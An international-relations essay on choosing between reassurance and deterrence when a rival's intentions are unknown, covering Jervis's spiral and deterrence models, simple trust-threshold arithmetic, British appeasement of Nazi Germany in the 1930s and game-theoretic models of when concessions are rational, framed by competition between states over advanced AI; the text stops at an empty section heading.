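# Reassurance and deterrence when a rival's intentions are unknown, from the 1930s to AI competition

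## The choice a government faces when it cannot read its rival

Reassurance and deterrence are the two main ways a government tries to keep a rival from attacking or exploiting it. Reassurance means trying to convince the rival, through words or actions, that the government does not intend to attack or exploit it. Deterrence means preventing an action by making the rival expect that it will fail or bring consequences that outweigh the gain. The better choice depends on what the rival wants, which governments usually do not know. Scholars of international relations have studied this problem mostly through the two world wars and the Cold War. Governments face it again in the competition over advanced artificial intelligence, where each side has reason to wonder whether the other wants safety or dominance.

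Even a simple threat can fail if a government misunderstands its rival. The political scientist Robert Jervis explains in *Deterrence and Perception* that a rival weighs what it would gain from an act against how severe and how likely it thinks the punishment would be. Early in the twentieth century, Theodore Roosevelt warned both factions in a Cuban conflict that he would send in troops if they raided American property. Each faction thought the troops would help its own side, so both began raiding American property.

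The larger mistakes concern what the rival wants. A government can threaten and arm against a rival that meant no harm and so turn it into an enemy, or it can hold back while a rival that did mean harm takes advantage. *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub 2009) gives examples of both. In a 1950 speech, Secretary of State Dean Acheson left South Korea outside the line that the United States would defend, and in July 1990 Ambassador April Glaspie failed to tell Saddam Hussein that Washington would fight for Kuwait if necessary. Invasions followed in both places. Schaub's example of needless firmness is Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, which he hoped would deter an American attempt at regime change. This example fits less neatly, because the United States had sponsored an invasion of Cuba in 1961 and Khrushchev had grounds for worry.

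Both errors are serious, because arming against a peaceful rival can do more harm than wasting money. A rival that doesn't know the other side is peaceful may see the weapons as a threat. Richard Perle, who later became a US assistant secretary of defense, overlooked this when he argued that doubt about Soviet intentions was itself a reason to build up American arms. He reasoned that the country would need the weapons if the Soviets were aggressive, and would only have wasted money if they were not. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, cites the remark as an example of how people with peaceful intentions commonly assume that the other side knows they are peaceful.

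### Greedy, insecure and mixed states

In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) describes the two usual pictures of a challenger by motive. A greedy state wants to change the status quo to serve nationalist aims, prestige, ideology or its leaders' ambitions. An insecure, or security-seeking, state wants to protect itself, though it may arm heavily, seize a buffer zone or even conquer a neighbour to do so. The arithmetic further on depends on a more exact definition, based on preferences. A security-seeking state prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a rival's restraint, while a greedy state prefers the reverse.

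A security-seeking state, by that definition, can still be aggressive. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the example of France in 1799. The Directory, the committee then governing the country, sought no new conquests but believed that only an offensive could protect the Republic and its satellites, so France's neighbours had to deal with its army whatever its motive.

The standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it. Deterring an insecure state can create a security dilemma, John Herz's 1950 term for a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so that both may end up competing. Jervis notes that a householder can bar the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states often lack such options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy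 able to do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. The British saw Germany's new fleet as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right, but that they often overlooked that the Germans knew their own trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

Many real states fit neither picture. Glaser calls them mixed, meaning both greedy and insecure. He suggests Russia as a prime example, fighting in Ukraine both because it believes Ukraine should belong to Russia and because NATO's expansion frightened it. A mixed state will exploit restraint, so its rival needs a strong deterrent, but the deterrent also adds to the state's fear, which may make it harder to deter. If Russia is mixed, Glaser thinks, the West probably never had a good option. Giving up NATO expansion might have delayed the invasion without preventing it, while the slow, uncertain offer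 of membership to Ukraine may have alarmed Moscow without deterring it. The definition by preference correctly counts a mixed state as greedy, but leaves out how much its behaviour depends on its fear.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Chapter 3 of Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* gives two accounts of how misjudging a rival leads to war. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2017 course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* describes the steps in each.

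In the spiral model, a state punishes or threatens a rival, expecting it to behave better. The rival instead becomes angry or frightened, and widens its aims or becomes more willing to fight for them. The first state concludes that its action was too mild and takes a harsher one. Two states with only minor differences can escalate to war this way.

In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions, again expecting the rival to behave better. The rival believes its threats won the concessions, so it makes more demands and more threats. When the conceding state changes course and warns that it will fight, the rival does not believe it, goes too far and sets off a war. Both sides must misjudge for war to start this way, whereas a spiral can start from one side's misjudgement.

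Jervis nicknamed the models after the First and Second World Wars, but warned in 1988 that neither war fits its model well. The Second World War would have happened even if Hitler had judged his opponents' resolve correctly, and the powers of 1914 may have read each other's intentions fairly accurately.

If the spiral model holds, conciliation keeps the peace and threats endanger it, but if the deterrence model holds, the reverse is true. Suppose a state restricts trade with a rival and the rival responds by building more missiles. An official who accepts the spiral model will think the rival is frightened and want to ease the restrictions, while a colleague who accepts the deterrence model will think the rival is probing for weakness and want to tighten them. The two officials agree on the facts, and neither has made a mistake in logic. Jervis therefore regards the long quarrel between the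 two camps as more a dispute about what particular states intend than a dispute between theories.

Rising hostility does not settle that dispute, because a real conflict of aims also produces hostility. From the 1930s to 1941, the United States and Japan exchanged threats and countermeasures, culminating in the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis argues that this apparent spiral mostly revealed an existing conflict, since Japan would risk defeat rather than give up dominance of China, and the United States would fight to prevent that dominance. Historians disagree in the same way about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet held that nobody wanted the war and that France and Britain inflated a trivial quarrel while trying to resolve it. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America was at stake from the beginning.

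A rival's actions are better evidence of its intentions when they go beyond what its own safety requires. In January 1939 Neville Chamberlain told Mussolini that German forces were already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and reasonably asked why Germany could want more arms. But the same reasoning misleads governments that underestimate how threatening they look. When the Obama administration shifted forces to East Asia in the "pivot", China believed that the American forces there were already ample and took the addition as a sign of hostility. Glaser treats this episode as an example of the security dilemma, in which each side mistakes the other's precautions for greed.

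The MIT OpenCourseWare handout also suggests asking whether the rival has large undeclared aims and whether it sees itself as an aggressor. A state that knows its aims are predatory will assume that others know it too, and will take any concession as a sign of weakness. Another question is whether the rival's claims are legitimate, at least in its own eyes, since giving way to a claim that everyone considers baseless sets a wider precedent. Strong states are more likely than weak ones to credit their own threats for any concessions they receive. These are sensible questions, but a government that cannot read its rival does not know the answer to the first.

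Governments have also tried asking rivals what they intend. The United States asked Stalin directly after the Second World War, and British officials often discussed asking Hitler. Eavesdropping would work better, but a rival that learned of it could plant reassuring messages. Even open archives do not always settle what a rival intended. Historians still cannot say whether Britain judged Germany correctly before 1914.

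Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, but he concedes that any such count is uncertain because scholars study conflicts more than quiet relationships. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled a single encounter and concluded that spirals between two security-seeking states should make up only a small share of observed conflicts. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) find that this share need not be small when encounters repeat and neither side knows how the other interpreted its last move.

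Some spirals involve no misreading. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera distinguishes cases in which a state makes a mistake from a tragic kind, in which it knows that its measures threaten others but sees no other way to be safe. The mistake may be to believe that threats make others yield, or to overlook whose interests it is hurting. His example of the second mistake is American troops approaching China's border on the Yalu River in 1950. Better information might have helped there, but it would do little for the tragic kind, where the trouble lies in what each side stands to lose.

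### How much trust restraint requires

A government that is uncertain about its rival's intentions has to act on a probability. Trust, written t, is the probability a state assigns to its rival being security-seeking. The level of trust at which restraint makes sense depends on the stakes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky work out the simplest case, a single encounter in which two sides simultaneously choose whether to hold back or compete. If mutual competition is worth 0 and mutual restraint is worth 1, the payoffs to a security-seeking state are as follows.

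| | Rival holds back | Rival competes |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 1 | −L |
| **State competes** | 1 − G | 0 |

L is what a state loses if its rival exploits its restraint, compared with mutual competition. G is what a state gains by reciprocating its rival's restraint rather than exploiting it. G is positive for a security-seeking state and negative for a greedy one, so a greedy state does better by competing no matter what its rival does.

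Assume that a security-seeking rival also holds back. The state then meets restraint with probability t and competition with probability 1 − t. Holding back is worth t − (1 − t)L on average. Competing is worth t(1 − G), since it yields nothing against a rival that competes as well. Holding back is at least as good when

t − (1 − t)L ≥ t(1 − G).

This simplifies to tG ≥ (1 − t)L, and so to

t ≥ L/(L + G).

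Restraint is worthwhile if the odds that the rival is security-seeking rather than greedy are at least L to G, where L is the loss from restraint towards a greedy rival and G is the gain from restraint towards a security-seeking one. In a low-stakes case where L and G are both 1, the government must be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival is security-seeking. In a high-stakes case where L is 9 and G is 1, it must be at least 90 per cent confident. For a government that is 80 per cent confident, restraint in the low-stakes case is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, against 0 for competing. In the high-stakes case restraint is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the government should compete even though it thinks its rival is probably security-seeking.

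The value of t depends heavily on the assumption that a security-seeking rival holds back. If fear or confusion led such a rival to compete even one time in ten, t would have to be 1 in the high-stakes case. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that mutual competition is always a possible outcome of this game, however much the two sides trust each other, because a state that expects its rival to compete does best to compete too. Restraint also requires trust on both sides. Suppose everyone knows that state A is security-seeking, but A has serious doubts about B. A will compete, and B, foreseeing this, will compete too, even if it wants only peace. A government therefore has to consider what its rival believes about it, even after it has judged the rival's intentions.

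### What moves the threshold

In his 1978 essay, Jervis argued that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that can withstand being cheated does not have to respond to the first ambiguous sign of a threat, and its restraint gives others less to fear. After the Napoleonic Wars, the Channel protected Britain, so it could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear and still stop him. Austria had strong powers all around it and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it reacted early and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

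A technology that might give one side a decisive advantage puts every state in Austria's position or a worse one. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that the other side can no longer recover its position or defend its interests. The victim of ordinary cheating falls behind, notices and catches up, so L is the harm from a few bad years, but after a decisive loss L includes everything the state would have had to bargain with from then on. The two camps in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb put very different values on L. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates believed that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". They could have disagreed about the programme even if they had held the same view of Soviet intentions.

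The advocates' arithmetic applies to anyone who expects advanced AI to yield a lead of that kind. The prize may also reduce G, since a large enough gain can tempt even a fairly satisfied state. With L = 9 and G = 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.95. If G fell below zero, the state would by definition have become greedy, even if its leaders and ideology had not changed.

Both L and t are judgements, and governments facing the same rival can differ on each. After the First World War, France valued security more highly than Britain did, and throughout the interwar period it also saw Germany as more of a threat. With a high L and a low t, France kept a large army and reacted quickly to German assertiveness, which Jervis thinks may have caused needless hostility in the 1920s. The British, more relaxed on both counts, risked conciliating an aggressor.

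Jervis also named two features of the military situation that ease the dilemma. One is the offence-defence balance, which favours defence when it is easier to protect and hold territory than to advance, destroy and take it. A state can then offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces for less than a dollar, and in a crisis it gains nothing by striking first. In terms of the threshold, L is low. Beliefs about the balance matter as much as the facts. In 1914 the powers thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, but they were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. Nuclear weapons make real defence impossible, but the certainty of retaliation has much the same effect, since each side can be safe from attack without being able to disarm the other.

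The other feature is whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Where they can, a state that wants only security can buy weapons that would be inadequate for conquest. Others can recognise it by what it buys, which gives them a reason to trust it, and a shift towards offensive arms gives them warning. Jervis's examples include fortifications and Russia's railways, which Russia built to a broader gauge than its neighbours' so that no army, including its own, could easily run trains across the border. Few weapons are so clear, and the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Attackers use defensive arms too. Hitler built forts, and Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft defences to cover its troops.

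An advantage for the defence can make states safer but also make it harder for them to earn trust. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that this advantage encourages every state to acquire defensive arms, so a state has to make large concessions to show that its motives are benign.

Splitting one large bargain into many small ones lowers L in each and lets each side see how the other behaved before continuing. Around 1960 some American analysts thought both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. That would have lowered the Soviet Union's L, but it would also have taken away some of America's power to coerce it. A unilateral concession may raise the rival's trust while leaving the state that makes it more exposed, with a higher L. A government that wants to show restraint without becoming a victim of it therefore needs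 to know which moves lower L, which raise t, and which do both.

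## What the 1930s show about concessions to an aggressive state

Britain's dealings with Nazi Germany from 1935 to 1939 are the standard example of a greedy state exploiting another's restraint. Britain made or accepted a series of concessions, most of which left it or its allies more exposed when Germany made its next demand. This policy is usually called appeasement, which means making concessions to a rival in the hope of satisfying it or postponing conflict. Scholars still argue over which of these hopes motivated the British government.

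### From the naval agreement to the guarantee of Poland

The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany only a small navy. In the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935, Britain agreed, without consulting France, to let Germany exceed that limit and build a fleet up to 35 per cent of the size of its own. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied the Cabinet and intelligence papers for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) and found that most British decision-makers at the time thought Hitler's aims were limited. They expected him to seek some border changes in central and eastern Europe and the return of some colonies, and they believed his assurances about western Europe.

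On 7 March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, which the Treaty of Versailles had made a demilitarised buffer for France and Belgium. The zone covered all German territory west of the Rhine and a strip 50 kilometres wide to the east, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1955). Germany had joined Britain, France, Belgium and Italy in guaranteeing the arrangement in the Locarno Pact of 1925, but Hitler now said that a Franco-Soviet treaty had broken the spirit of the pact. Britain did not resist. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, concluded that nobody could trust Germany to keep its treaties. Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, still thought Germany was an opportunist with limited aims. Germany could now fortify its western frontier, which gave it more freedom to act in the east.

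Hitler annexed Austria on 12 March 1938, when Chamberlain was prime minister. The British Cabinet had been discussing the danger since mid-February, but no minister proposed even a threat, because they took Britain's military weakness for granted (Pischedda 2022, *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect*, citing the minutes). Chamberlain reasoned that Hitler's policy was to bring Germans into the Reich, and that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would contradict it. The annexation gave Germany Austria's industry and a new, open frontier from which to attack Czechoslovakia.

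In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain flew to Germany three times, and at Munich on 30 September Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Hitler have it. The Czechoslovak government took no part in the conference. After his first visit Chamberlain had written to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Halifax, his foreign secretary, was less sure, and told the Cabinet that Hitler had conceded nothing and was behaving like the victor in a war he had not had to fight.

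German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939, and Chamberlain told his ministers that they could no longer rely on any assurance from the Nazi leaders. By the end of the month Britain had guaranteed Poland, and in April it guaranteed Greece and Romania. Hitler invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain declared war two days later.

### Lost power, lost credibility and lost allies

A rival can exploit a concession because it transfers material power, suggests that the conceding state will not fight, or discourages that state's allies. In the case of Munich, the material transfer is the easiest to document. Czechoslovakia mobilised more than a million men in September 1938. Its defences included about 10,000 light pillboxes and more than 200 heavy blockhouses, many of them in the territory ceded to Germany at Munich. On 28 April 1939 Hitler listed for the Reichstag what his army had taken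 after occupying the rest of the country, including 469 tanks, 2,175 guns and over a million rifles. Germany also acquired the Škoda works, one of the largest arms makers in Europe. When Germany attacked in the west in May 1940, three of its ten panzer divisions relied heavily on Czech tanks.

The historian Williamson Murray, whose work Pischedda draws on, argued that the Czechs would have inflicted much heavier losses in 1938 than the Poles did a year later, because they had mountains and fortifications. Fighting would probably also have destroyed the Czech arms that Germany instead took intact. British ministers understood that they could hope to beat Germany only in a long war, which would give a naval blockade and the Empire's wealth time to take effect. Each German gain in central Europe brought raw materials that made such a war easier for Germany to survive. In the terms of the previous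 section, the concession raised L, the loss Britain would suffer if Hitler exploited its restraint again.

Some of the evidence about resolve comes from Hitler himself. According to notes of a meeting on 22 August 1939, he told his generals that their enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich. *I fear another Munich Agreement is in the making*, an interview published by the Berlin think tank LibMod, explains the invasion of Poland much as the deterrence model would: Hitler expected Britain and France to give way again.

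There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. Treisman notes in *Rational Appeasement* (2004) that scholars have found only sketchy evidence that governments consider a state irresolute because it once declined to fight. Also, if Jervis is right that war would have come even if Hitler had judged his opponents correctly, Munich's effect on their reputation affected when war came more than whether it came.

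The effect of concessions on allies is harder to trace. Machiavelli, whom Treisman quotes, warned that a ruler who yields to a threat will find his supporters "growing cooler". Czechoslovakia had treaties of mutual assistance with France and the Soviet Union, and in June 1938 Halifax wrote a paper on possibly modifying them. He thought that if Germany went beyond the Sudetenland, it would do so defensively, out of worry about those treaties. He was applying the reasoning of the spiral model to a state that intended conquest. Easing Germany's supposed fears would have meant weakening the alliances that could have helped to stop it.

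France abandoned its Czech ally at the Munich conference, to which the Soviet Union was not invited. Britain and France negotiated for a Soviet alliance from April to August 1939, but Stalin signed a pact with Hitler on 23 August. Stalin might have signed even without Munich, because Hitler could offer him a share of Poland and Britain could not. Munich did, however, deprive Britain and France of Czechoslovakia as a potential ally.

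### What the British looked at

Whether these concessions were foolish depends partly on what a careful observer could have known. Yarhi-Milo compared three accounts of how governments judge an adversary's intentions. In the first, they look at the adversary's current actions, especially those that are hard to fake or reverse. In the second, they look at changes in its military capabilities. In the third, her own, which she calls selective attention, leaders give most weight to information that is vivid or fits what they already believe, while intelligence services rely on the weapons they are used to counting. She concludes that selective attention fits the British record best. She ranks the accounts in much the same way in the chapter *British Decision Makers’ Perceptions of Nazi Germany’s Intentions* of her 2014 book, with strong support for selective attention, adequate support for current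 actions and weak support for military capabilities.

Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, was the first to become alarmed. By mid-1934 he had concluded that Hitler meant to overturn the order in eastern Europe soon. He based this on Germany's past conduct, the militarisation of German society and what the Nazis were writing, broadcasting and teaching, and he urged his colleagues to listen to the Germans themselves. Hostile statements may deserve more weight than friendly ones, though theorists tend to discount both. A government planning aggression has an obvious reason to offer assurances and much less reason to announce its aims.

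In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he would doubt Germany had aggressive intentions towards Britain until it went back on the naval agreement. It was sensible to say beforehand what would change his mind, but he chose a poor test. The German fleet was still growing towards its 35 per cent limit, so Hitler gave up almost nothing by keeping the agreement. He renounced it on 28 April 1939, in the same speech where he listed the captured Czech arms.

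Chamberlain trusted his own impressions of Hitler. During the Sudeten crisis he told the Cabinet that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler and that Hitler would not go back on his word. Several colleagues thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. The following winter, intelligence reports that Hitler was considering an attack in the west persuaded most ministers that his plans might not be limited. But Chamberlain preferred Henderson's reassuring dispatches almost until the day German troops reached Prague.

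Yarhi-Milo thinks the occupation of Prague changed Chamberlain's mind partly because Hitler had humiliated him by breaking a promise made to him directly. That may be so, but a simpler explanation is that the occupation was clearer evidence of Hitler's aims than anything he had done before. The Rhineland was German soil, and Austria and the Sudetenland were largely German-speaking, so a leader who wanted only to unite the Germans could have done everything Hitler did up to Munich. Occupying Prague fitted the aim of domination but not the aim of unity. Halifax gave this as his reason for thinking it significant, and Chamberlain had in effect named the same test a year earlier. But leaders who waited for such clear proof got it only when Czechoslovakia was lost.

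The Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, assessed Germany by counting its divisions and aircraft, partly because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence. Whenever they did discuss Germany's intentions, they inferred them from its rearmament, and they expected Hitler to wait until his forces were ready. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be prepared for war before January 1942. That November the British military attaché in Berlin correctly predicted war in the autumn of 1939, because he thought the German army would be at its most efficient then.

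Hitler used a different standard from the Chiefs. When his generals objected in 1938 that the army was not fully prepared, he replied that it only had to be stronger than its opponents at that moment, because by the time it was fully prepared, its opponents would be too.

### Was Britain buying time?

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that Britain appeased Germany mainly to gain time. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat, thought the military balance had already tipped towards Germany by the Rhineland crisis, and expected rearmament to tip it back by the end of the decade. They distinguish gaining time, whether to rearm or to find allies, from two other purposes of appeasement, which are to resolve a rival's grievances and to settle a lesser threat in order to concentrate on a greater one. They reject much of the traditional view,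 which is that British leaders were naive about Hitler, that their concessions encouraged him to demand more, and that a firm stand would have deterred him, led to his overthrow at home or brought a quicker victory.

There is good evidence that ministers cared about having time to rearm. According to the National WWII Museum's *Sympathy for the Neville*, official planners had concluded by early 1935 that Britain would not be ready to fight Germany until 1939, even if it began rearming at once. In letters to his sisters, Chamberlain described the need to build up British power in the same terms he used in public, so this was probably not just an excuse for his critics.

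The claim that Chamberlain expected a war is more doubtful. He went on trusting Hitler's promises for months after Munich, as his reliance on Henderson shows. The historian Tim Bouverie (2019), in *Did Appeasement Allow the British Breathing Space to Rearm?*, writes that when Halifax and other ministers urged Chamberlain to speed up rearmament after Munich, he refused, saying that he had brought back peace. That answer makes it unlikely that he saw the agreement as a way to gain a year to prepare.

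The two interpretations are easier to reconcile if Chamberlain was unsure whether concessions would satisfy Hitler. He could hope that they would and rearm in case they did not, and a concession that postponed war would serve both purposes. The political scientist Christopher Layne attributes a plan of this sort to him, in which Britain would use the time to build an air force strong enough to deter Germany without having to fight. Whether the aim was to deter Germany or to fight it later, the delay would help only if it improved Britain's position relative to Germany.

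It did not, on most of the measures that Pischedda collects.

| | 1938 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| French divisions per German division on the western front | 5 | 2.5 |
| French divisions per German division overall | 1.4 | 1 |
| German panzer divisions | 3 | 6 |
| Divisions in the British expeditionary force | 2 | 4 |
| Germany's western fortifications | Early stage | Nearly complete |

Both sides were unready for war in the air at the time of Munich, and both improved afterwards. Between October 1938 and September 1939, the number of British military aircraft grew by 91 per cent and the number of German ones by 179 per cent. On a broader index that combines military, industrial and demographic strength, Germany's share of the great powers' total rose from 14 per cent in 1934 to 24 per cent in 1939. Britain's share rose from 9.5 to 13 per cent, but the combined British and French share slipped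 from 19 to 18.5 per cent.

Defenders of the policy can point out that in the year after Munich, Britain largely replaced its obsolete fighters with Hurricanes and Spitfires and expanded its radar network, and that it badly needed both in the summer of 1940. But Germany also gained many more of its own best fighter, the Bf 109, during that year. The Bf 109's range was so short that Germany could not have sustained a bombing campaign against Britain without first conquering France or Belgium. Germany was much less likely to do that in 1938, when it had only three panzer divisions and would have had to deal with the Czech army too, so the delay helped create the danger that Britain's air defences averted in 1940.

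Murray concluded that a war in 1938 would have been hard but would have ended in Germany's defeat with considerably smaller losses. This conclusion is less certain than the data in the table, because he had to guess how the French would have behaved. A French offensive was unlikely in 1938. In September 1939, French forces still greatly outnumbered the Germans on the western front, but they made only a token advance while Poland fell.

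British opinion also constrained the government. The official historian Norman Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, describes appeasement as the product of a national attitude. Neither Chamberlain nor his predecessor, Stanley Baldwin, had to trick or bully the country into it, and the Chiefs of Staff substantially supported it. A government that fought for Czechoslovakia in 1938 might have had less public support than one that fought after Germany occupied Prague in March 1939. The delay may therefore have made the country somewhat more united, a benefit that counts of army divisions don't measure.

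Ministers could have seen the military trend at the time. An intelligence report of February 1937 put the German army's growth at 15 divisions a year. That October, a plan to expand the Royal Air Force faster aimed for roughly the same front-line strength by the summer of 1941 that Germany was expected to have in late 1938. Pischedda concludes that ministers' error was mainly a failure to consider that Germany would keep rearming. He calls this competition neglect, a habit of considering one's own future improvement while treating the competitor's strength as fixed.

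His best evidence is the Cabinet meeting of 22 March 1938, which set British policy until Munich. Halifax and Chamberlain argued against trying to deter Germany and proposed pressing the Czechs for concessions instead. One minister, unnamed in the minutes, granted that Britain was short of aircraft and guns, but asked, "Would the relative position be any better tomorrow?" He pointed out that within a couple of years Germany might use the resources of central and eastern Europe to win a long war, and he wanted Britain to guarantee Czechoslovakia at once. The reply was that in two years the air force would have modern aeroplanes and the anti-aircraft defences would have modern weapons. This was true, but it did not address whether Britain would be stronger relative to Germany. No minister asked the Chiefs of Staff how letting Germany absorb Czechoslovakia would affect the balance of power until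 16 September, and they had not finished their study when Chamberlain signed at Munich.

Competition neglect may not be the whole explanation. Ministers dreaded air raids, and people who expect their cities to be bombed may want to delay it even if they know their relative position will get worse. Still, the unnamed minister had asked the right question. Delaying war through a concession is useful only if the conceding state gains more strength from the delay than its rival gains from the delay and the concession together. British ministers closely tracked their own gains but paid little attention to what Germany would get from Austria and Czechoslovakia.

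### What one case can teach

Hitler was extreme even among greedy rulers. He wanted far more than any concession could give him and was willing to go to war for it. The 1930s are therefore good evidence of what happens when a government gives valuable territory to a ruler like him, but poor evidence of how a frightened state, or one with a single limited claim, would respond to the same concessions.

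The case is also so prominent that it distorts how people remember other concessions. In *Giving In is not always Giving Up*, Bronchtein (2017) argues that people call a policy appeasement only when it resembles Munich, which makes failure almost part of the definition. Her less familiar cases include Sweden's acceptance of Norway's secession in 1905, Britain's concessions to China at Hankow in 1927, and China's border agreement with Pakistan in 1963. They also include American policy towards Iraq in the 1980s, which counts against concessions.

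Broadening "appeasement" to include ordinary bargains, such as border agreements in which both sides give something up, makes the policy look safer than it is. Treisman criticizes earlier defenders of appeasement for this and uses the word only for unilateral concessions. He still finds cases that worked, mainly in the British Empire, where giving way to some challengers saved strength for deterring others.

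Political leaders have compared many kinds of rivals to the aggressors of the 1930s. Record writes in a monograph for the US Army that no historical event has influenced American decisions to use force since 1945 more than the appeasement of Nazi Germany. Harry Truman applied the analogy to Korea. George W. Bush, speaking to the German parliament in May 2002, compared global terrorism to Nazism and said that governments could not appease it.

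The comparison with Russia is stronger because the sequence of events is similar. In the LibMod interview, the seizure of Crimea and parts of Donbas in 2014 is called "Putin's Rhineland", a test of the West that met little resistance and encouraged the full invasion of 2022. But if Russia is a mixed state, as Glaser suggests, the example of Hitler doesn't help much in dealing with its fears.

The analogy is weaker for Iran. Senator Ted Cruz called the 2015 nuclear agreement "the worst betrayal since Munich", according to The New Republic. But Iran was far weaker than the United States, and it accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, whereas Hitler received a fortified region of another country in return for a promise. A critic could still object that sanctions relief would pay for missiles and militias, but that objection depends on how much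 power the agreement transferred and how well inspectors could enforce its limits, and the events of 1938 do not settle either question.

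## When giving ground is rational

A government has to decide whether to concede before it knows how much its rival wants, so a concession that ends badly may still have been the better choice when it was made. The failure of Britain's concessions to Hitler therefore does not show that governments should never concede. Political scientists have used game theory to work out when conceding is the better choice, for a state with one rival and for a state with several.

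### A declining state and a rival with unknown aims

Powell's *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (1996) models Britain's position in the 1930s. A state is losing power relative to a rival that wants to change the status quo, and it does not know how much change would satisfy that rival. The declining state would rather meet limited aims than go to war, but if the rival's aims are unlimited, it would rather fight soon, because it grows weaker the longer it waits.

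*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) describes Powell's earlier version of the model as a game of timing. The rising state decides when to stop making demands, and the declining state decides when to stop meeting them and fight. Powell fixed the pace of demands and concessions in advance, so the two states do not bargain over terms.

The declining state learns about its rival by conceding. If the rival then stops, the concession has secured peace. If the rival makes another demand, the declining state has more reason to suspect that the rival's aims are unlimited. If the declining state stood firm early, it would fight from a stronger position, but it might be fighting a rival that a little more would have satisfied. Powell finds that the declining state generally makes a series of concessions. It stops when the strength it would lose by waiting outweighs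 the chance that one more concession will be enough.

Some invented numbers show how the choice works. Suppose that war now would cost the declining state 40, and that a concession costs 10. A rival with limited aims will be satisfied with the concession. A rival with unlimited aims will take it and attack later, in a war that costs 60 because the declining state is weaker by then. Let q be the chance that the rival's aims are limited. The state pays 10 for the concession in either case and faces the later war with probability 1 − q, so conceding is better when

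10 + 60(1 − q) < 40,

which means that q must be more than 0.5. This q is not the same as trust, t. A greedy state may want only one province, and getting it may satisfy that state even though it would have exploited any restraint it met.

With more rounds, the same arithmetic produces a series of concessions. Suppose the declining state thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that one concession will satisfy the rival, a 20 per cent chance that it will take two, and a 20 per cent chance that nothing will. Each concession is a loss of 10, and the loss from war rises from 40 to 60 to 80 as the state waits. The state makes one concession, and the rival demands another. It is now equally likely that a second concession will satisfy the rival and that nothing will. If the state fights at this point, it loses 60. If it concedes again, it loses 10 and faces an even chance of a war in which it would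 lose 80, for an average loss of 50, so it concedes. If the rival makes a third demand, the state knows that nothing will satisfy the rival, and fights.

The state has then lost 100 in total, compared with 40 if it had fought at the outset. It was still right to concede, because the average loss from this plan was only 30 when it made the choice. To show that a government was wrong to appease, a critic has to show that it misjudged the odds or how much it would lose by waiting. The evidence that British ministers gave little thought to Germany's continuing rearmament supports this kind of criticism.

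Levine and Ohanian (2024), in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, argue that letting an attack pass can be a sign of strength. In their model, a challenger can make a small attack and then a larger one. Some challengers will make the small attack whatever the defender threatens. Of these, the "sincere" ones then stop and the "hard" ones go on. A credible threat can deter all other challengers. The defender gains nothing by punishing a sincere challenger, because that challenger would have stopped anyway, so the defender does better to wait and see which kind it faces. If its threats are credible, threatening to punish only the larger attack is enough to keep the deterrable challengers from attacking at all.

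Letting the small attack pass reveals weakness only when a weak defender would lose so much by punishing it that it would rather go back on its threat. In that case, a strong defender punishes the small attack to show that it is not weak, and a challenger that escapes punishment goes on to the larger attack.

Turkey is one of their examples of a sincere challenger. It invaded Cyprus in 1974, met almost no response, and in the next 49 years attacked neither the Greek part of the island nor Greece. They also see Chamberlain as a leader who let a small attack pass but was committed to punishing a larger one, as he did when Germany invaded Poland. This seems too generous to him, because their model assumes that punishing the challenger is no harder after the first attack, whereas Germany gained Czechoslovakia's arms and factories before it invaded Poland.

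Fear of what a rival may do later can also be a reason to stand firm. Gurantz and Hirsch, in *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence*, show that a defender can credibly threaten war even over a very minor transgression if it is a good test of whether the challenger will be belligerent in future. The defender might not care enough about the transgression itself to fight over it, but it might well fight a rival willing to risk war for so little.

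### Several challengers and limited means

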